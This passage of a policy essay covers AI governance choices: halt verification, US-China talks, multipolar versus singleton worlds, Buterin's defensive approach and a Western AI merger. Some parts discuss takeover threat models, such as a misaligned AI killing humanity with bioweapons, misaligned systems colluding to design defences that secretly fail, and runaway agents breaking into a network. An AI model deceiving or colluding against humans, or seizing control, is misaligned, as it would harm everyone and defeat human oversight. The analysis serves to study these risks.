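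Researchers have proposed several ways to check on chips, including built-in devices, outside auditors and protection for whistleblowers. Together, these might catch what any one of them missed. But Barnett and Scher, who support a ban, list about 400 open research questions, including how to monitor data centres that governments already know about and which computers would need monitoring. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium partly because, without working verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

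Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that believes building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction. They propose that governments first create an "off switch", the technical and legal ability to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and then use it to halt the most advanced work, possibly for decades, once they have the will to. They compare this plan with three other possible futures: a US national project to dominate AI, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another.

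| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse by terrorists and others | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are their own judgements, not measurements. They list the difficulty of setting up a halt as a separate drawback, so the halt's low ratings seem to apply to one that works. A ban that half the world's governments obeyed might be more dangerous than the table suggests, because the most careful developers would stop while others continued. Someone who thinks AI will be fairly easy to control would rate the national project much better.

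Supporters of a ban disagree about how to enforce it. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, wrote in *Time* that countries should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think the fear of such a conflict would probably be enough, provided leaders understood how dangerous a race would be. A ban enforced by airstrikes would carry many of the same risks as MAIM, although an agreed rule and regular inspections should leave less room for mistakes.

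### Where governments and companies stood in late 2026

American policy in 2026 combined parts of all these approaches. The United States still restricted sales of its best chips to China, but in December 2025 President Trump had said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a more powerful chip than the rules had previously allowed. According to Anthropic, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against distillation. In his June essay, Amodei called for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, coordinated with allies, and praised two other bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step.

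In September Amodei published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Anthropic promised to accept such evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These promises don't commit either company to a particular pace of development.

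Amodei's two essays are consistent if the United States intends to use part of its lead for safety. Suppose it is eight months ahead, as CAISI estimated in the spring, and works at half speed while China continues at full speed. Its lead would last 16 months. A 24-month lead would last four years, so a longer lead would allow a longer slowdown without China's help. But Amodei also wants international cooperation, and China may be reluctant to slow down alongside a country that is trying to deny it chips.

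Trump and Xi Jinping took a small step towards cooperation at the White House in September, when they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the talks would begin by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

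US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more details in a speech on 10 November, covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue would advance when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit on 18 and 19 November. He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in command of them. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Bessent stressed that they would keep competing and that their interests would sometimes differ.

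Nothing he described would limit what either country builds or let inspectors into a data centre, so the dialogue falls far short of the agreement that Katzke and Futerman want. It could still make a race or a standoff less dangerous. If a training run failed because of a bug, or runaway AI agents broke into a foreign network as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, one government might mistake it for an attack by the other. A direct channel would let officials ask what happened before they retaliated.

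## Policies for a world with several powers

A direct channel between Washington and Beijing is most useful if neither government can dominate the other. Many people expect this balance to last. Some hold what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine", the belief that AI will take over much human work without letting one country defeat all the others. Others expect superintelligence but think several powers will have it at about the same time. Governments have to choose policies before anyone knows whether they are right, and a policy that suits a balanced world can be a mistake if one actor is about to get far ahead of the rest.

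### Three kinds of multipolar world

People use "multipolar" for at least three different situations:

- Rival states in balance: the United States, China and perhaps others have AI good enough to protect themselves, and no higher authority can make them obey a rule.
- Many companies under law: several developers compete, while a government controls the use of force and can inspect them, fine them or shut them down.
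- Capabilities spread to almost everyone: anyone who can buy or rent a fairly powerful computer can run AI that could do great harm.

A world can have one of these features without the others. A country with ten competing AI companies could still dominate every other country. Two superpowers could balance each other while each ran a single secret project and kept advanced AI from its own citizens.

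### What people fear from one power and from many

A single dominant power, or singleton, could oppress everyone, and nobody outside it could intervene. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom lists what limits the damage when one state goes wrong today. Better-run states may overtake or even invade it. Its people can emigrate, foreign science and technology gradually reach it, and reformers can point to more successful countries. None of this would restrain a bad singleton. Even a well-meaning one might keep a ruinous policy for centuries, because it would have no other country to compare itself with.

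Suppose every government has a 10 percent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. In a world of ten independent countries with equal populations, one would become a tyranny on average, and a tenth of humanity would live under it. Under a world government, there would be a 10 percent chance that all of humanity lived under tyranny. The average harm is the same, but the chance of all ten countries becoming tyrannies would be one in ten billion, and the free ones could help the others recover. Real countries are less independent because they copy and conquer one another, but the difference would still be very large.

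A world with several powers can fail in other ways. The powers may build weapons that none of them would want if they could trust each other. The least careful of them may cause a disaster that the others worked hard to avoid. They may also see a danger clearly and still fail to agree on limits.

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* examines how bad these failures could get. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to the hypothesis, continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police can't reliably stop every small group, no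 authority can make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result. Devastation here means at least the death of 15 percent of the world's population, a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade, or something equally bad.

Three of Bostrom's examples roughly match the three kinds of multipolar world. "Easy nukes", in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, shows the danger when capabilities spread to almost everyone. He thinks more than one person in a million might be willing to use such a weapon whatever the punishment. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide, and if the police stopped 99.9 percent of them, about eight would still succeed.

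Rival states face the danger Bostrom calls "safe first strike", in which whoever attacks first survives and the other side does not. He lists AI and swarms of killer drones among the technologies that might create it. Competing companies are closer to his example of a much worse form of global warming, where many actors each do a little damage because it benefits them. If every AI company skipped a few weeks of safety testing to keep up with the others, no single company would have caused the resulting accident.

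### The case for some central power

Bostrom concludes that only two measures would protect against most black balls: policing good enough to stop almost any dangerous act in advance, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. His most extreme illustration of the first is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a collar fitted with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, which is less than 1 percent of world output and less than half of what the world spends on its armed forces.

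But surveillance would do little to restrain rival states, because a government that controls its own citizens perfectly can still attack its neighbours. Bostrom thinks it might even make war more likely, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments good at collecting taxes and conscripting soldiers. For the "safe first strike" scenario, he proposes that a global institution dismantle all nuclear weapons and inspect every country, or keep its own arsenal in case someone cheats. An institution that could enforce this against every state would be close to being a singleton.

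States could set up such an institution by agreement, without any one country winning an AI race, and it could leave them free to run most of their own affairs. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force, against opponents with significant power, could be damaging and dangerous. He also acknowledges that a world government would be a single point of failure if a harmful ideology took hold in it, and he doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

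In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is moving the world towards easy mass destruction, and he warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom leaves the hypothesis open, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His argument therefore gives a reason to prepare for central control of particular dangers, such as engineered diseases, but a much weaker reason to put all military power in one place now, because the harm from a bad singleton does not depend on whether the hypothesis is true.

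### The case for balance and defence

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for spreading power and making the world harder to attack. He was replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published that April. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. In 2030 it secretly infects most people with biological weapons and then kills them within hours.

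Buterin objects that the leading AI in this scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay much as they are now. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put air filters, ultraviolet lamps and virus detectors in buildings.

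Buterin estimates that such defences could cut the spread of airborne diseases 10- to 20-fold. Better air might reduce transmission fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold cut. He says this would stop even measles. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold cut would lower that to between 0.7 and one, so outbreaks would die out or barely continue. A tenfold cut would lower it only to between 1.2 and 1.8, so the disease would keep spreading. His claim therefore holds only near the top of his range, and an engineered disease might spread faster than measles. But the defences don't have to work perfectly, since a good chance of partial failure might deter an attacker.

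He takes a similar view of hacking. An attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder would have the advantage for a while, but if everyone had one, developers could find the serious flaws before releasing their software. He wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them, as a defence against propaganda. All of this depends on local authorities having police and drone defences that the leading AI doesn't control, can't disable all at once, and can't persuade the authorities to abandon.

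Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that it is dangerous to build up one AI power and hope that it behaves well. But he thinks even a six-month lead would probably be too long for defenders to overcome. Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that six months matters little if building the physical means of a takeover takes years. Davidson's point applies more strongly to robot armies than to hacking.

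The two sides also disagree about whether to "armor the sheep" or "hunt down all the wolves", in Buterin's phrase. Kokotajlo points out that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour would be impractical. Eliezer Yudkowsky adds that people seldom build defences before a disaster. Barnett and Scher doubt that defensive technology can keep up with biological weapons, which seem much easier to make than to defend against. Defenders would have to refit millions of buildings to stop a single working disease.

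The researcher Abram Demski raised the more basic problem that the defensive technology would itself come from AI. If all the best systems were misaligned and allied with one another, they could secretly design defences that didn't work. Wu argues that people would be safer under several AI systems than under one, because the systems might block one another's attempts to wipe out humanity. Lukas Finnveden expects that if there were several superintelligences and all were misaligned, they would overthrow humanity together and share what they gained.

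Suppose five companies each have a 20 percent chance of building superintelligence that reliably serves people. If their chances are independent, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one succeeds, but a 99.97 percent chance that at least one fails. Having several companies helps if one good system can protect everyone, but increases the danger if one bad system can destroy everyone. Demski also notes that the companies would use similar data and methods, so their chances would not be independent. If they all succeeded or failed together, five companies would offer no more protection than one.

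### How the best policy changes

The table shows what a government might do in two worlds. The middle column assumes the government expects to lead and trusts itself with the power.

| Policy | If a decisive lead is possible | If several powers will stay in balance |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing open-weight models | Withhold the best ones, so that rivals can't use them to catch up | Release most of them, so that no one controls access |
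| Sharing cyber-defence tools | Share with allies and keep some flaws secret | Share repairs widely, even with rivals |
| Merging AI projects into one | Merge, to pool chips and guard secrets | Keep several, so that they can check one another |
| Speeding military adoption | Hurry, because the advantage may last only months | Adopt proven tools quickly and test autonomous weapons for longer |

Someone who thinks a decisive lead is possible but trusts nobody with it may prefer much of the right-hand column. This is close to the position of Buterin, who wants technology to spread because he fears what happens if one actor gets far ahead.

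Releasing a model's weights gives followers the finished product of the leader's research, and the leader can't take it back. That is a serious loss if a lead of a few months could be decisive. In a world with several balanced powers, release mainly prevents a few companies or governments from deciding who may use AI. But a state with a million chips can run far more copies than a hobbyist, so release equalises the quality of AI more than the quantity. A new release also changes less than it seems to, because the best open models are already only about half a year behind in hacking.

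If small groups could use a model to kill millions, releasing it openly might help to balance the great powers and still be a disaster, because a balance between states does not deter terrorists. Astral Codex Ten predicts that hacking will scare governments before bioterrorism does, and that it will bring intense pressure to restrict open models. Even Buterin does not think open release alone justifies speeding up the most advanced AI, and he supports a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

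**Cyber-defence tools.** A leading power that hopes to win by hacking loses a possible weapon each time it helps a rival fix a software flaw. If it can't expect to win that way, it gains more by fixing flaws in software that both sides use than by saving them for attacks. It also benefits if its rivals can trust their warning systems in a crisis. But attackers can also use tools that find flaws for defenders, so it is safer to send a rival the fixes than the tools.

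**Military adoption.** If a lead will last only a few months, an army that spends a year on tests may waste it. When rivals have similar AI, rushing brings less advantage because they can soon copy a new weapon, and rushing also raises the risk of accidents and an arms race. Speed still has some value, though. If both sides have equally good models, the side that uses them better may win, so slow adoption could do more harm between closely matched powers than a small gap in model quality. A government could reasonably hurry with logistics, repairs and drone defence while delaying weapons that choose their own targets.

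### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether the West's leading AI companies should merge into one project, an option that might appeal to anyone who fears that China could gain a decisive lead. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, but it calls this very uncertain.

Pooling chips would speed up American progress. Suppose that each year the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient, a combined 12-fold improvement. If four equal companies put all their chips into one training run, they would have four times the computing power, equal to just under seven months of progress at that pace. This one-time gain could nearly double an eight-month lead, but China could merge its own companies in response.

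Forethought gives other reasons the gain might be smaller. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and it might provoke China to blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically hard to use its longer lead to pause for safety work.

Merging Western AI companies into one project would reduce the pressure on them to rush. Forethought notes that regulation could also do this, and that competition has some safety benefits because companies examine one another's products and publish safety research to look more responsible. It is also unclear whether a merger would protect secrets better. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and more government help, but it would also be a more valuable target, so rivals might attack it earlier and harder.

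Forethought's main objection is that one project would concentrate power. Outsiders would have less access to advanced AI, and fewer independent experts could notice misconduct or a hidden loyalty. A well-designed project could limit this by doing only basic training and safety tests, then sharing models almost as good as its best with private companies that would adapt and sell them. But Forethought has seen no plan that would reliably make the project keep to these rules once it had enormous power. The government also has less need to own the developers because it can exert a great deal of control without a merger, as it did in June 2026 when its order forced Anthropic to disable two models.

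To keep one company from getting too far ahead, Forethought suggests making the leader sell competitors the weights of models that used a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. Effective computing power grows with better algorithms as well as more chips. If it grows 12-fold a year, a tenfold gap is about 11 months, so the rule would change little while the top Western companies are only weeks apart. If AI research accelerated until developers gained a factor of ten every month, the rule would keep competitors within about a month of the leader. But a month might then be enough for the leader to do great damage, and every sale would create another copy for spies to steal.

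Governments could also develop advanced AI together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this option, though most of the series comes from a line of research that Forethought does not plan to continue. Such a project might come closest to a singleton formed by agreement, and it would need the same protection against misuse by whoever ran it.

### When a policy is worth the gamble

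Suppose a policy gains *a* if a decisive lead is possible and loses *b* if it isn't, and let *p* be the probability that it is possible. The policy pays on average when

*pa* > (1 − *p*)*b*,

which means that *p* must be greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*).

In this example with invented numbers, three advisers are considering a merger of American AI projects. They count a lasting dictatorship as 100 points of harm, so each percentage point of dictatorship risk counts as one point. If a decisive lead is possible, the merger makes it less likely that an authoritarian rival wins but more likely that a small group seizes power at home. The difference between these two changes in risk is *a* points. If no decisive lead is possible, all three think the merger does two points of harm by weakening competition and reducing access to AI.

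| Adviser | Fall in risk from the rival | Rise in risk at home | *a* | *b* | The merger pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 8 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 22% |
| Doubter | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Opponent | 3 | 5 | −2 | 2 | Never |

If all three put *p* at 40 percent, only the supporter favours the merger, and new evidence that raised *p* to 60 percent would not change anyone's mind. The doubter expects China to speed up in response, which halves the gain against that rival. The opponent thinks the merger is worst when its supporters consider it most necessary, because someone who took over the project could also use a decisive lead. To change their minds, the doubter would need evidence about China's likely response, and the opponent would need evidence about safeguards at home.

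The threshold also depends on *b*. If the supporter came to believe a merger would damage a balanced world by six points instead of two, the threshold would rise from 22 to 46 percent, and with an estimate of 40 percent the supporter would oppose the merger too.

The formula also assumes that the policy doesn't change *p*, but a merger might. Buterin thinks governments can influence whether the leading AI becomes strong enough to overpower everyone else, and Forethought thinks good rules could make a decisive advantage very unlikely. At a *p* of 40 percent, the supporter expects a merger to gain 1.6 points. Suppose the merger raises *p* to 50 percent, and that without it a decisive lead would bring a 20 percent chance of the rival's victory. The formula then gives a gain of 2.5 points, but the added danger subtracts two, which leaves an expected gain of 0.5.

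### Measures that might help either way

Better cyber defence seems useful in any world. A leader can protect its models from theft, a weaker country can resist attack, and the public gets safer hospitals and power grids. The case is strong for civilian services, because each country still benefits if its rivals protect theirs too. It is weaker for AI data centres, because stronger defences would also make a dangerous project harder to stop without missiles. If every city depended on one company's AI for protection, whoever controlled or hacked that company could disable all the defences at once, so Buterin prefers locally developed and open-source systems.

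Whoever leads in AI, air filters and early detection protect people from diseases released by terrorists, by accident or by hostile AI. But a country that had these defences while its enemies did not might be more willing to use a biological weapon, so it is safer to spread the defences widely.

Secure nuclear command reduces the chance of an accidental war between equals and makes a decisive lead harder to gain. Only a government that hoped to disarm its rivals would be worse off. Bostrom notes that American plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis before both superpowers had reasonably secure second-strike forces, which they acquired by the mid-1960s. But he adds that some ways of gaining security threaten the other side. Enough missiles in hardened silos might ensure that a country could retaliate, but also allow it to destroy its rival's weapons first.

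A "secure" command system should always work when a leader gives a lawful order and never launch by mistake, but these goals can conflict. An automatic trigger would help with the first and endanger the second. Better communications and protected backups are safer, especially if people still make the decision. If an attacker has an 80 percent chance of blocking each of three independent links, adding two similar links cuts the chance that all are blocked from 51 to 33 percent. Improving the original three instead, so that each has a 50 percent chance of being blocked, cuts it to 12.5 percent.
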